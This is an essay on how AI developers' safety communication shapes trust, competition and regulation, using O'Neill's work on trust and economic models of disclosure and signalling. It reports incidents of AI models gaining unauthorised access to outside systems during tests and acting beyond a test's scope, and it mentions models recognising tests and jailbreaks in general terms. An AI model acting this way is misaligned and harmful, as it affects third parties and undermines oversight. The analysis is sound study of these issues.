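# Public trust in AI developers: how what companies say about safety affects reputation, competition and regulation

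## What trust in an AI developer means and how companies talk about safety

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large AI models and sell access to them. They publish a good deal of unfavorable information about their own products, including test results suggesting that a model could help someone attack a computer network, admissions that users can get round its protections, and reports of accidents. They also warn that the technology as a whole might end in catastrophe. Safety communication is anything a developer says in public about the risks of its AI systems and what it does about them. Disclosure is a narrower term for publishing information about risks, test results or incidents that outsiders could not otherwise see.

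Most of what outsiders know about AI and its risks comes from the companies developing it, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and the Trump administration has encouraged those companies to police themselves. Readers of a safety report therefore have to decide how far to trust the company that published it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reputation

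Trust is people's willingness to rely on a company whose conduct they cannot check for themselves. The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave an influential account of trust in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), a set of excerpts from those lectures, argues that people who have a proof or a guarantee do not need trust. Trust is still necessary because no guarantee is complete. For example, people who rely on an auditor to check a firm's accounts have to trust the auditor.

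A company is trustworthy if it deserves the reliance people place in it, and it can be trusted without being trustworthy, or the reverse. Bernie Madoff kept the confidence of hundreds of investors for almost two decades while cheating them of billions of dollars, and more trust would have helped only him. In the Gresham College lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill said that misplaced trust is useful to people who deceive others. O'Neill therefore told a business audience that the sensible aim is well-placed trust together with well-placed mistrust, in a briefing published as O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017). To place either well, a person has to judge whether the company is honest, competent at the task in question, and reliably both.

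A company's reputation is what a given audience has come to expect of it from its record, so it can have different reputations with different audiences. James Bardrick, who ran the bank Citi in Britain and appeared with O'Neill at the 2017 event, spoke of wanting "a set of desired reputations" with different stakeholders. Safety researchers might know an AI developer for its caution, while programmers know it for blocking harmless requests.

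A company's reputation also helps outsiders judge its claims. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos from general release, saying it could find exploitable flaws in nearly all important software. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said he was taking the company's word for this because Anthropic had demonstrated many of the flaws, large technology and security firms were cooperating with it, and a false claim would quickly backfire.

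Honesty and competence need separate treatment because one announcement can improve a company's reputation for one and damage its reputation for the other. According to the security commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's risk report revealed an eleven-month gap in a filter related to chemical and biological weapons, which the company had not noticed earlier. A reader could reasonably think less of the company's competence and more of its honesty after that disclosure. O'Neill held that deceit does much more damage than honest error. A stranger who gives wrong directions in good faith is irritating, but a liar intends to mislead, and people who discover the lie have reason to doubt everything else the liar says.

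A company's motives are harder to establish than its mistakes. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed actions by Anthropic that fit poorly with its professed concern for safety. One was a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which the company's models had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin with a list of costly decisions, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. As Mowshowitz recounted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei also granted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for every one of them. Some suspicion of this kind may be good. A speaker on a 2008 panel, recorded in the British Academy's *Trust in Public Life*, distinguished suspicion of motives from a loss of trust and called such suspicion healthy, in moderation, when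 dealing with power.

### Transparency and its limits

In the fourth Reith lecture, *Trust and Transparency*, O'Neill doubted that publishing more would increase trust. She argued that transparency ends secrecy but does not prevent the deception that ruins trust, because people can deceive in public documents too. Authors who know that everything they write will become public may be less truthful or write only bland generalities. A large amount of unsorted material can also confuse readers further, unless someone they already trust sorts it for them. On O'Neill's account, trust is supported by the chance to trace a particular claim to a particular source and run some checks on it. In 2017 she added that people short of time or knowledge often cannot access, understand or assess published material. Few customers will read the 186-page August 2026 risk report, and fewer could test its claims.

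O'Neill's historical argument is weak. She observed that trust seemed to recede as transparency advanced, but in the same lectures she argued at length that polls are poor evidence of such a decline. Even a real decline would not show that openness caused it. She also conceded in 2017 that transparency gives institutions some incentive to meet the standards expected of them. The part of her argument that holds up is the conditional claim that disclosure helps people place trust well to the extent that they, or someone acting for them, can check what is disclosed.

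### The kinds of safety communication

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Most of the frameworks set capability thresholds. For instance, the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* calls for automated filters, vetted access for trusted users, and security controls if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. All twelve companies described protections for models on release, while nine gave conditions for halting a release and eight gave conditions for halting development. Because a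 framework is mostly a set of promises, outsiders can test it only later, by comparing it with what the company did.

A developer publishes a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, classed the model as the company's first external release to reach its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that the model had become worse at resisting attempts to bypass its protections, and that it had adjusted the model's refusals in response. Such results depend heavily on how the company built its tests. In a research post about its own work, which Ryan reported in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic said that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on a set of tests somebody wrote.

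A risk report covers all of a company's models at a given date. Anthropic's policy requires one every three to six months, including an overall judgement of the danger and whether the benefits justify it. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the section on misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) sets out its argument in eight numbered claims, then lists ways the argument could fail, such as models recognising tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in that edition. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says the reports improve transparency but notes that they still rest largely on self-reporting.

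A bug bounty is a form of safety communication in which a company pays outsiders to find and report flaws, inviting them to prove it wrong. In mid-2026, Anthropic opened a programme on the platform HackerOne for researchers who had found ways past the cybersecurity protections of its model Claude Fable 5.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an incident report from Anthropic, covers four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a batch of transcripts, and staff found the fourth case only while assembling material to share with METR. The company then scanned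 some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The victims of an incident can confirm or dispute a report like this, but only the company could have searched for cases nobody had noticed.

Executives' warnings and voluntary pledges give outsiders the least to verify at the time they are made. In September 2026 Amodei called for the leading laboratories to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Companies made joint pledges at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Anthropic (2026) keeps a public page on how it is meeting its own pledges.

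### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Much of this material concerns safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train the model to decline dangerous requests. They also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block them when a request or an answer looks harmful, and they review past use for patterns of abuse.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a few specific behaviours, perhaps barely dangerous ones. A universal jailbreak, the kind developers fear most, unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks. "Jailbreak" in a headline could mean either, and as of mid-2026 the industry had no agreed scale of severity. This mattered in June 2026, when the US imposed export controls on Fable 5 after a report of a single bypass whose seriousness Anthropic disputed.

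Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that making any model fully proof against jailbreaks is "probably impossible". One reason is that classifiers make mistakes, and users can word requests in unusual ways to cause them. Another is that developers have to anticipate every method of attack, because attackers need only one that works and can keep trying new ones after others are blocked.

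The other reason is that stricter safeguards also block legitimate users. Many requests are ambiguous, since a programmer looking for flaws to fix asks much the same questions as a criminal looking for flaws to exploit. A developer can block more criminals by setting the filter to stop anything that is not clearly innocent, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate users. A filter that refused everything would be perfectly safe but useless. Readers can therefore learn little about whether one developer is worse than another from an admission that safeguards can fail. They would learn more from how hard the safeguards are to break and how much harm follows when they fail.

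### What each audience can check

The public can try a chatbot and read what its maker publishes. But ordinary users cannot determine whether the model would help a skilled attacker, or find out what the model does inside the company. They can decline to use the product, but O'Neill's remark that nobody can opt out of public harms still applies to them.

Paying customers know more than the public about a few things. A software firm can test a model on its own work, count how often the safeguards block legitimate requests, and move to a competitor if it dislikes the results. It learns much less about rare failures or attacks on other customers.

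Investors get financial accounts and, when a company prepares to sell shares, a formal statement of its risks. Anthropic filed such a statement, an S-1, with the US securities regulator in 2026. The law punishes material falsehoods in these filings, a protection that readers of a blog post lack. Investors still cannot test a model's safeguards themselves.

Governments can check the most when companies give them access. The UK's AI Security Institute tested a later model, Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute had published the problem before Anthropic did. American officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested Fable 5's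 safeguards, and Anthropic wrote that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Because this is the company's account of a government finding, a careful reader would give it less weight than a report from the testers.

Independent evaluators could check a company's safety claims for the public, but they work on terms the company has agreed to. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

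A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had much wider access. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted parts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the heavy redactions in METR's accompanying study made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them as necessary to avoid giving rivals a guide to faster progress.

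Some aspects of an AI developer, such as its culture, are barely visible from outside. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with each major launch, resigned in October 2026 and said the leading companies were not nearly careful enough. In his resignation statement, quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he traced the problem to company culture, which he said lay deeper than particular rules or laws could reach.

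### Three open questions

Candour can both raise and lower trust in the same reader. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting its problems plainly in the GPT-6.2 card, but the problems alarmed him. Whether less expert readers react the same way is an empirical question.

It is unclear whether trust increases profits. A company that spends money on safeguards and annoys some customers with them may win others who value caution, or it may lose business to a rival that keeps quiet about safety.

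Anthropic's current policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI's analysts hoped that rivals would copy the new reports, but worried that they would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

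No single kind of evidence can settle these questions. Economic models predict what companies would disclose if they and their customers reasoned as the models assume, which real people may not do. Experiments can isolate the effect of a single admission, but the participants usually have nothing at stake. Polls can cover whole populations, but O'Neill pointed out that they force people to average their judgements. Someone who trusts a doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack still has to give one answer. People also tell pollsters they distrust industries whose products they keep buying. Their purchases are better evidence of trust when they have a real alternative, although price and quality also affect what they buy. The chemical, medical and aviation industries have decades of experience with disclosure, though under different laws and with more familiar dangers. Statutes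 and court filings record how governments and litigants used a company's statements, regardless of how the public reacted to them.

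## What economic models predict about who discloses risks

Sellers usually know more about their products than buyers do. Since the 1970s, economists have modelled what sellers will tell their customers. Their best-known result is that if sellers can prove their claims, nearly all of them will disclose the quality of their products even if no law requires it. In practice, many sellers don't disclose it, and much of the later research is about why.

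### Unravelling

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gave the example of a box that can hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and may be vague about the number, but cannot lie. A seller who promises at least six apples must have exactly six, because one with seven could have promised seven and charged more. A seller who promises nothing must have an empty box. Buyers therefore assume the lowest quality consistent with what the seller has disclosed, and a seller who foresees this does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them, and called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism".

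Economists call the process unravelling. Suppose five AI developers have safeguards worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 to buyers. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. Buyers know the five figures but not which developer has which, so they value a silent developer at the average figure of those still silent.

1. While all five are silent, buyers value each at 30. The firms worth 40 and 50 can do better than that, so they disclose.
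2. The silent firms are now worth 10, 20 and 30, and silence earns 20. The firm worth 30 discloses.
3. Silence now earns 15, the average of 10 and 20. The firm worth 20 discloses.
4. Only the worst firm is left. Buyers know it is worth 10, and it gains nothing by either speaking or keeping quiet.

The firm worth 20 publishes its poor result because buyers would otherwise mistake it for a worse firm. AI companies may include some of the unflattering material in their system cards for the same reason, so its presence isn't necessarily evidence that a company is unusually honest.

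Grossman showed that even a monopolist would disclose, because buyers suspicious of its silence would pay less. In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a survey of this literature, Dranove and Jin (2010) concluded that a costly law requiring disclosure would be unnecessary if the model were right. But they listed the assumptions it needs. Quality has to lie on a single scale, and sellers have to know their own quality fully and disclose it for free, without worrying about how competitors will respond. Buyers have to be alike, know the range of quality on offer, pay more for every improvement and draw the right conclusion from silence.

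AI safeguards do not meet most of these conditions. A model might refuse every request about biological weapons and still help to write malware, so people may disagree about which of two developers has better safeguards. Some customers would pay less for a model with stricter filters because the filters block their own work.

Silence about AI risks is also common. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, examined the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies and found that 32% of the top 100 acknowledged no AI risk. Among the developers of general-purpose AI in the sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. This is a loose test of unravelling, because a company can name a risk without proving how well it handles it, and the sample leaves out several leading developers whose shares were not listed. Still,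 if customers and investors assumed the worst about silent companies, fewer companies would probably stay silent.

### Why firms stay silent

The simplest reason some firms stay silent is the cost of disclosing. Suppose each of the five developers must spend 12 to disclose. If all are silent, buyers value each at 30. The best firm would keep 50 − 12 = 38 by disclosing, so it does. Buyers then value each silent firm at 25, so the firm worth 40 also discloses, because it keeps 28. The remaining firms are worth 10, 20 and 30, and buyers value each at 20. The firm worth 30 would keep only 18 if it disclosed, so it stays silent, and only two firms disclose.

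The outcome also depends on what buyers expect. If they expect the firm worth 30 to disclose, they value a silent firm at only 15, so the firm worth 30 does better by disclosing and getting 18. It is therefore also stable for three firms to disclose, although all three of the weaker firms are worse off than when only two disclose. A norm that every serious developer publishes a system card could work the same way, by making silence look worse.

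Robert Verrecchia worked out the general case in 1983. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the condition in a simple form. If disclosure costs *c*, a firm discloses only when its value is above a threshold *T*, where

*T* − *c* = the average value of the firms below *T*.

If values are spread evenly between 10 and 50 and the cost is 12, the disclosure threshold is 34. The threshold rises with the cost, and once the cost reaches 20, nobody discloses. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, reports Verrecchia's further result that more precise information lowers the threshold, because withholding it harms the firm more. Better safety tests might therefore make developers more willing to publish the results.

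Running a test and writing it up probably costs a large developer little, but the information it gives away may be worth much more. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals, such as a breakthrough they cannot copy, from good news they can use themselves. A firm gains publicity from publishing either kind, but the first also deters competitors while the second strengthens them. A developer that publishes a high score for resisting jailbreaks gives little away, but one that explains how it trained the model to resist them gives rivals the method. Anthropic's redactions in METR's study of the company's research speed fit this account.

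Disclosing a flaw can also cost a company by helping attackers. Smith mentions a common criticism of Verrecchia's model, that it assumes disclosure costs every firm the same. For AI safeguards, disclosure probably costs more when the flaw is more serious, since a description of a large unrepaired gap is more useful to a criminal. Buyers who assume the worst about a silent company may then be right that it has a flaw, but wrong to think less of it for keeping quiet until the flaw is fixed.

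Some firms withhold information that would help neither rivals nor attackers. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers do this. The better-known one is that outsiders cannot tell whether a silent manager has anything to report. For example, suppose five of ten developers have tested their safeguards and found them worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The other five have run no tests and cannot prove that they haven't, and their safeguards are worth 30 on average. If the two worst of the tested firms keep quiet, buyers will value the safeguards of each of the seven silent firms at the average, (10 + 20 + 5 × 30) / 7, or about 25.7. Both firms therefore do better than if they had disclosed their results of 10 and 20.

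As more developers run tests, it becomes harder to hide bad results by staying silent. With one untested developer for every ten that had run tests, a silent developer would be valued at about 16.7, and only tested developers worth 10 would choose silence. So a rule that developers must run certain tests could make silence a stronger sign of bad results, even if it did not require them to publish anything. The same reasoning applies to accidents, since a developer that has reported no incidents may have had none or may never have looked. Anthropic found three of its four cases of unauthorised access only because it searched its old transcripts.

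Unravelling also fails if some buyers don't infer enough from silence. Suppose half of them value a silent firm at 30, the average of all five, while the other half reason correctly, and a silent firm earns the average of the two valuations. The firms worth 50, 40 and 30 still disclose, but the firms worth 20 and 10 stay silent because silence earns them 22.5.

In a laboratory game reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it was not. Many recipients were too trusting when information was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Customers of AI companies get little such feedback about rare and serious failures, so they may be slow to become more sceptical.

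Sometimes even the best firm has reason not to disclose. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette makers, who were all reluctant to disclose long-term harms, even if some brands were less harmful than others, because disclosure would reduce demand for every brand. The AI developer with the best safeguards may hesitate for the same reason if safeguards are weak across the industry. It may also fear that publishing a good score this year will oblige it to publish next year's score even if it is worse.

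All of these models also have trouble explaining why managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites a statistical study of company forecasts in which the standard models could not account for how often this happens. The models assume that managers care only about today's price, but managers may also want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear a lawsuit if the news comes out later. Both motives could apply to an AI developer that reports its own incidents, and an outsider would find it hard to tell them apart.

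### Signals and cheap talk

Grossman's argument covers only claims that someone can easily check afterwards. A doctor can prove which medical school he attended, but patients have no agreed way to test his claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. An AI developer's claim that its model is the safest available is of the same type.

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that cost nothing to make and that nobody can verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's standard 1982 analysis found that cheap talk can convey some information if speaker and listener want roughly the same thing, and conveys less as their interests diverge. Suppose a developer's safeguards are equally likely to deserve any rating from 0 to 100, and the developer always wants customers to rate them 10 points too high. In the model, it can then credibly send only two messages, "below 30" and "above 30", and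 customers respond with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A developer at exactly 30 would like a rating of 40, which is 25 points from either answer, so it has no preference between the messages. A finer scale would not be credible, because some developers would exaggerate to get into the next category. Customers learn nothing if the developer wants a rating 25 or more points too high, or simply wants the highest rating it can get.

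A claim can be more credible when it comes with a sacrifice. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) treated education as a way for talented workers to show employers their talent. Spence's later chapter *Signaling, Screening, and Information* explains that employers can see education but not productivity, and that each year of education costs one group of workers less than another. The signal depends on this difference in cost. Suppose customers will pay 10 more for a model from a careful developer, and a careful developer can delay a release at a cost of 5 because it needed the time for testing anyway. If the delay would cost a careless developer 15, only the careful one will delay, and customers can tell which is which. If the delay costs both of them 5, both will delay and customers learn nothing, even though each company has made a sacrifice.

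This weakens a common argument about Anthropic's sincerity. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) recounts that in November 2023 OpenAI's board offered Dario Amodei the job of chief executive, or a merger, and that he declined. Dubach calls this the most expensive credibility signal Amodei could have sent. Amodei certainly gave up a lot, but his refusal was a signal in Spence's sense only if someone who cared less about safety would have given up more by declining. That may be true of a person who mainly wanted to run the leading company, but not of one who expected Anthropic to overtake OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons is a clearer case. The Defense Department then labeled the company a "supply-chain risk", and a company indifferent to those uses could have avoided the dispute by agreeing.

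Real safety statements fall into all three classes, and some of them move from one to another.

| Statement | Type | Why anyone should believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Risks listed in Anthropic's share-sale filing | Verifiable disclosure | The law punishes material falsehoods |
| Anthropic's report of unauthorised access by its models | Partly verifiable disclosure | The victims can confirm what happened to them, but outsiders cannot confirm that the search was complete |
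| Test scores in a system card | Verifiable if outsiders can rerun the tests, otherwise cheap talk | Another laboratory could get a different result |
| A bug bounty with large rewards | Costly signal | A developer with weak safeguards would have to pay for more flaws |
| Withholding Claude Mythos from general release | Costly signal, if a careless developer would have lost more | The company gave up sales |
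| A promise in a safety framework | Cheap talk when published | Outsiders can later compare it with what the company did |
| The September 2026 call for laboratories to slow down | Cheap talk until a company slows down | Backing the call cost little |

Admissions of fault are harder to fit into these models. Few outsiders could check Anthropic's disclosure of an eleven-month gap in one of its filters, but a company has little reason to invent something so embarrassing. It might, however, admit small faults so that people believe its larger, more flattering claims.

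Whether a statement is disclosure or cheap talk also depends on what the company is willing to show. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, noted that many economists doubt any announcement not backed by a costly signal. He defended treating announcements as verifiable on the grounds that managers learn about their firms by reading and drafting budgets, which someone else could inspect. AI developers likewise have test logs and transcripts, and they can make many of their claims verifiable by letting an outsider read these records.

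### Leading or waiting for rivals

Developers also watch each other. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to publish a detailed risk report. The table gives the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same choice.

| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Company discloses** | 4 | 1 |
| **Company stays silent** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose two companies each decide whether to disclose a risk. Each receives a payoff of 4 if both disclose, perhaps because joint disclosure reassures customers about the whole industry, and 2 if both stay silent. A company that discloses alone receives only 1, because it gets bad headlines and loses some customers to its silent rival, which receives 3. If each company expects the other to disclose, both do, since 4 is more than 3. If each expects silence, both stay silent, since 2 is more than 1. Both outcomes are stable because neither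 company gains by changing course alone. An industry could therefore remain silent for years although every firm in it would prefer that all of them disclosed.

Whether a company discloses depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to disclose. If that probability is *p*, the company earns 1 + 3*p* on average by disclosing and 2 + *p* by staying silent, so it discloses if *p* is above one half.

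Both companies would disclose if one could choose first and the other could see its choice. If the leader disclosed, the follower would get 4 from disclosing and 3 from keeping quiet, so it would disclose too. The leader can foresee this, so it expects 4 from disclosing and only 2 from keeping quiet, and it discloses. On these numbers, a company that waits for its rivals is making a mistake, unless it doubts that they will respond. In other models, moving first is less attractive. Dranove and Jin describe one by Guo and Zhao in which the seller that moves first discloses less than it would if both moved at once.

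If customers are easily frightened and switch in large numbers, the payoff for staying silent while a rival discloses might rise from 3 to 5. Each company would then do better by staying silent, by 5 to 4 if its rival discloses and by 2 to 1 if its rival is silent. Both would end up with 2, although they could have had 4 if both had disclosed. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Disclosing first no longer helps, because the other company would stay silent and leave the first with 1.

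Repeated releases might lead two competing developers to disclose risks. Developers release models several times a year, and each can see whether the other disclosed last time. Suppose both disclose until one stops, and then neither discloses again. The company that stops first gains 1 in that round and loses 2 in every later round. It does at least as well by continuing to disclose if it values each round at least a third as much as the one before. A company has less reason to keep disclosing if it thinks it could soon gain a lead that rivals can never close, because later rounds would then matter little to it.

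The analysis depends on whether the silent rival's payoff is above or below 4, which nobody has measured. That payoff probably differs between practices. A company may lose few customers by publishing a system card but could lose a great many by pausing development. Anthropic's policy fits this view, since it separates what the company will do alone from what it only recommends to the whole industry.

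### What a mandate or an auditor changes

A law can change these payoffs. If regulators fine every silent company more than 1, disclosure becomes a company's best choice in both versions of the game, whatever its rival does. If they catch only one silent company in five, the fine must be above 5 to have the same effect.

The cost of a mandate depends on why firms were silent. In the example with a disclosure cost of 12, a law would make all five developers pay, 60 in total instead of 24, and buyers would learn only how to tell the three weakest apart. Dranove and Jin cite a proof by Jovanovic that mandatory disclosure is excessive if cost was the only reason firms were silent. The proof is of limited use for AI because it covers only buyers and sellers, and much of the harm from a failed safeguard would fall on people who never bought the product.

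More seriously, firms may avoid learning what they would have to publish. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it must disclose all the findings. An AI developer that must publish every incident could search fewer transcripts for them. Lawmakers could address this by requiring developers to search as well as report. Firms may also improve what they must publish and neglect everything else. Some US hospitals were suspected of avoiding the sickest patients to protect their published scores.

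Mandates can still change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite a study which found that listed companies in Britain cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8% relative to European peers after they were required to report them. Compliance with a reporting rule for AI would be harder to measure, because misalignment has no unit as clear as a tonne of carbon.

An outside auditor makes claims verifiable. This can restart unravelling where it had stopped because claims could not be checked, provided buyers believe the auditor. Dranove and Jin are pessimistic on that point. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a reason to rate them generously. Competition between auditors can make things worse, because sellers look for the most lenient one. Concern for reputation does not always help. A garage that tests car exhausts may attract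 customers by being known to pass cars easily, and some local authorities respond by sending anonymous cars to check the garages. The same doubts apply to evaluators who need an AI company's consent to review it.

Auditors also have to decide how much detail to publish. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, argue that rough grades can inform the public better than exact scores because middling firms are more willing to apply for them. In the example of the five developers, when an exact score costs 12 and only the top two apply, buyers value the other three at 20 and misjudge two of them by 10. Suppose the auditor instead gives one grade to firms worth 30 or 40 and a higher grade to firms worth 50. Buyers value firms with the lower grade at 35, so the firm worth 30 earns 23 after paying 12 for the grade, compared with 15 if it stays silent. It therefore applies, and buyers misjudge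 no firm by more than 5.

### Shared reputations and the threat of regulation

The models described so far assume that buyers can tell one company from another. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett argued in 2002 that the public often cannot, so firms in an industry share a reputation, much as villagers share a pasture. They called this a reputation commons. Suppose an accident at any one of five developers would reduce public confidence in all of them and cost each $6 million, or $30 million in total. A precaution that costs $10 million and prevents the accident is worthwhile for the industry, but no single firm will pay $10 million to save itself $6 million.

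King and his co-authors described two kinds of response. Firms can act together, as chemical companies did with their Responsible Care programme after the Bhopal disaster, or a firm can help the public to tell it apart from the others. Disclosure should serve the second purpose, but it can have the opposite effect. A reader who learns from one company's report that its models broke into other organisations' systems may conclude that all such models are dangerous. The company has then paid to produce the report, while rivals that disclosed nothing suffer only a share of the damage. The theory applies best when the audience can't easily tell firms apart, so it should describe the general public better than software companies that buy access to several models and compare them.

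Companies may also act voluntarily to avoid regulation. In 2000, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled companies that restrain themselves just enough to stop the public from demanding a law. How much is enough depends on the cost of campaigning. Suppose a law would give citizens protection worth 10, but campaigning for it would cost them 4 in time and money. They will not campaign if companies already provide protection worth a little over 6. If campaigning costs only 1, companies have to provide a little over 9. A greater threat of regulation should therefore produce more self-restraint, and the paper reported evidence that American firms cut toxic emissions more where membership of conservation groups had grown.

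This form of pre-emption need not harm anyone. Citizens end up at least as well off as they would have been after paying for a campaign, and companies avoid the stricter law. But this assumes that citizens can see how much protection they are getting, and that companies keep up their voluntary measures after campaigners stop pushing for a law. If citizens see only the announcements, a company could prevent a law worth 10 with promises worth nothing. Survey experiments have since tested whether voluntary action reduces public demand for rules.

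A company may also want more regulation. Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a firm can gain from an increase in its own costs if its rivals' costs rise by more. Suppose a compulsory audit costs a large developer $1 per unit sold and its small competitors $4. If the market price then rises by $2, the large developer earns an extra $1 per unit, and its total profit rises unless it loses too many sales at the higher price. Critics use this reasoning when they accuse AI companies that ask for rules of regulatory capture.

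The theory applies only if a rule burdens some companies more than others. It fits a licensing scheme that start-ups could not afford, or a rule that developers of freely downloadable models could not obey. It fits less well if the rule covers only the few largest developers, which can all pay for an audit. A reader who wants to judge a company's motives can therefore ask which companies the rule it supports would hurt most. A company sends a costly signal when it backs a rule that hurts it more than its rivals.

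### AI races and the "race to the top"

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is an early model of competition between AI developers. Teams race to build a powerful system first, and each can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows the race is close has more reason to skimp. This result would be weaker without the assumption that the race is a single contest with one winner. It is still a reason to separate information about safeguards from information about capabilities, which system cards often combine. Publishing how well safeguards work may build confidence, while publishing how capable a model is may speed up competitors.

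Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They argued that competition may lead companies to invest too little in safety, but that companies can sometimes solve this collective action problem. They argued that a company is more likely to cooperate if it trusts others to do so, gains a lot if everyone cooperates, loses little if it cooperates alone, gains little by exploiting others' cooperation, and expects a bad outcome if nobody cooperates.

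The first condition concerns the probability *p* in the disclosure game, and the other four correspond to its payoffs. In the original version, a company needed to think its rival more than 50% likely to disclose before it would disclose too. Raising the payoff from joint disclosure from 4 to 5 lowers that threshold to a third, and so does cutting the payoff from staying silent while the rival discloses from 3 to 2. Half a point is enough to produce the same drop if it changes the payoffs when the rival stays silent, either by raising the lone discloser's payoff from 1 to 1.5 or by cutting the payoff from joint silence from 2 to 1.5. A company that doubts its rivals will disclose cares most about what happens if they don't, so protecting those who disclose alone may be a relatively easy first step. For example, governments could promise not to treat a voluntary incident report more harshly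 than an incident they discover themselves.

Anthropic's founders made a stronger claim, which they called the "race to the top". As Dubach describes it, a company that cares about safety has to compete at the frontier, or less careful companies will set the standard. From that position it can publish its practices, hire the best researchers and influence policy, and rivals will copy what they see working. In the game, this means that customers or employees reward a company that discloses when its rival doesn't. If that company earned 3 instead of 1, and its silent rival earned 1 instead of 3, disclosure would be best whatever the rival did, so neither company would need to trust the other. The argument therefore depends on whether those rewards exist.

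The main evidence for a "race to the top" is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's. Dubach makes a good objection, which is that all three companies faced similar pressure from regulators and might have arrived at similar documents independently. Companies promised governments at the 2024 Seoul summit that they would publish such frameworks, so many of the later ones would probably exist even if no rival had wanted to copy Anthropic. But Anthropic's framework came first and gave governments a model of what to ask for, so it still had influence, though through governments rather than the market process that the "race to the top" describes.

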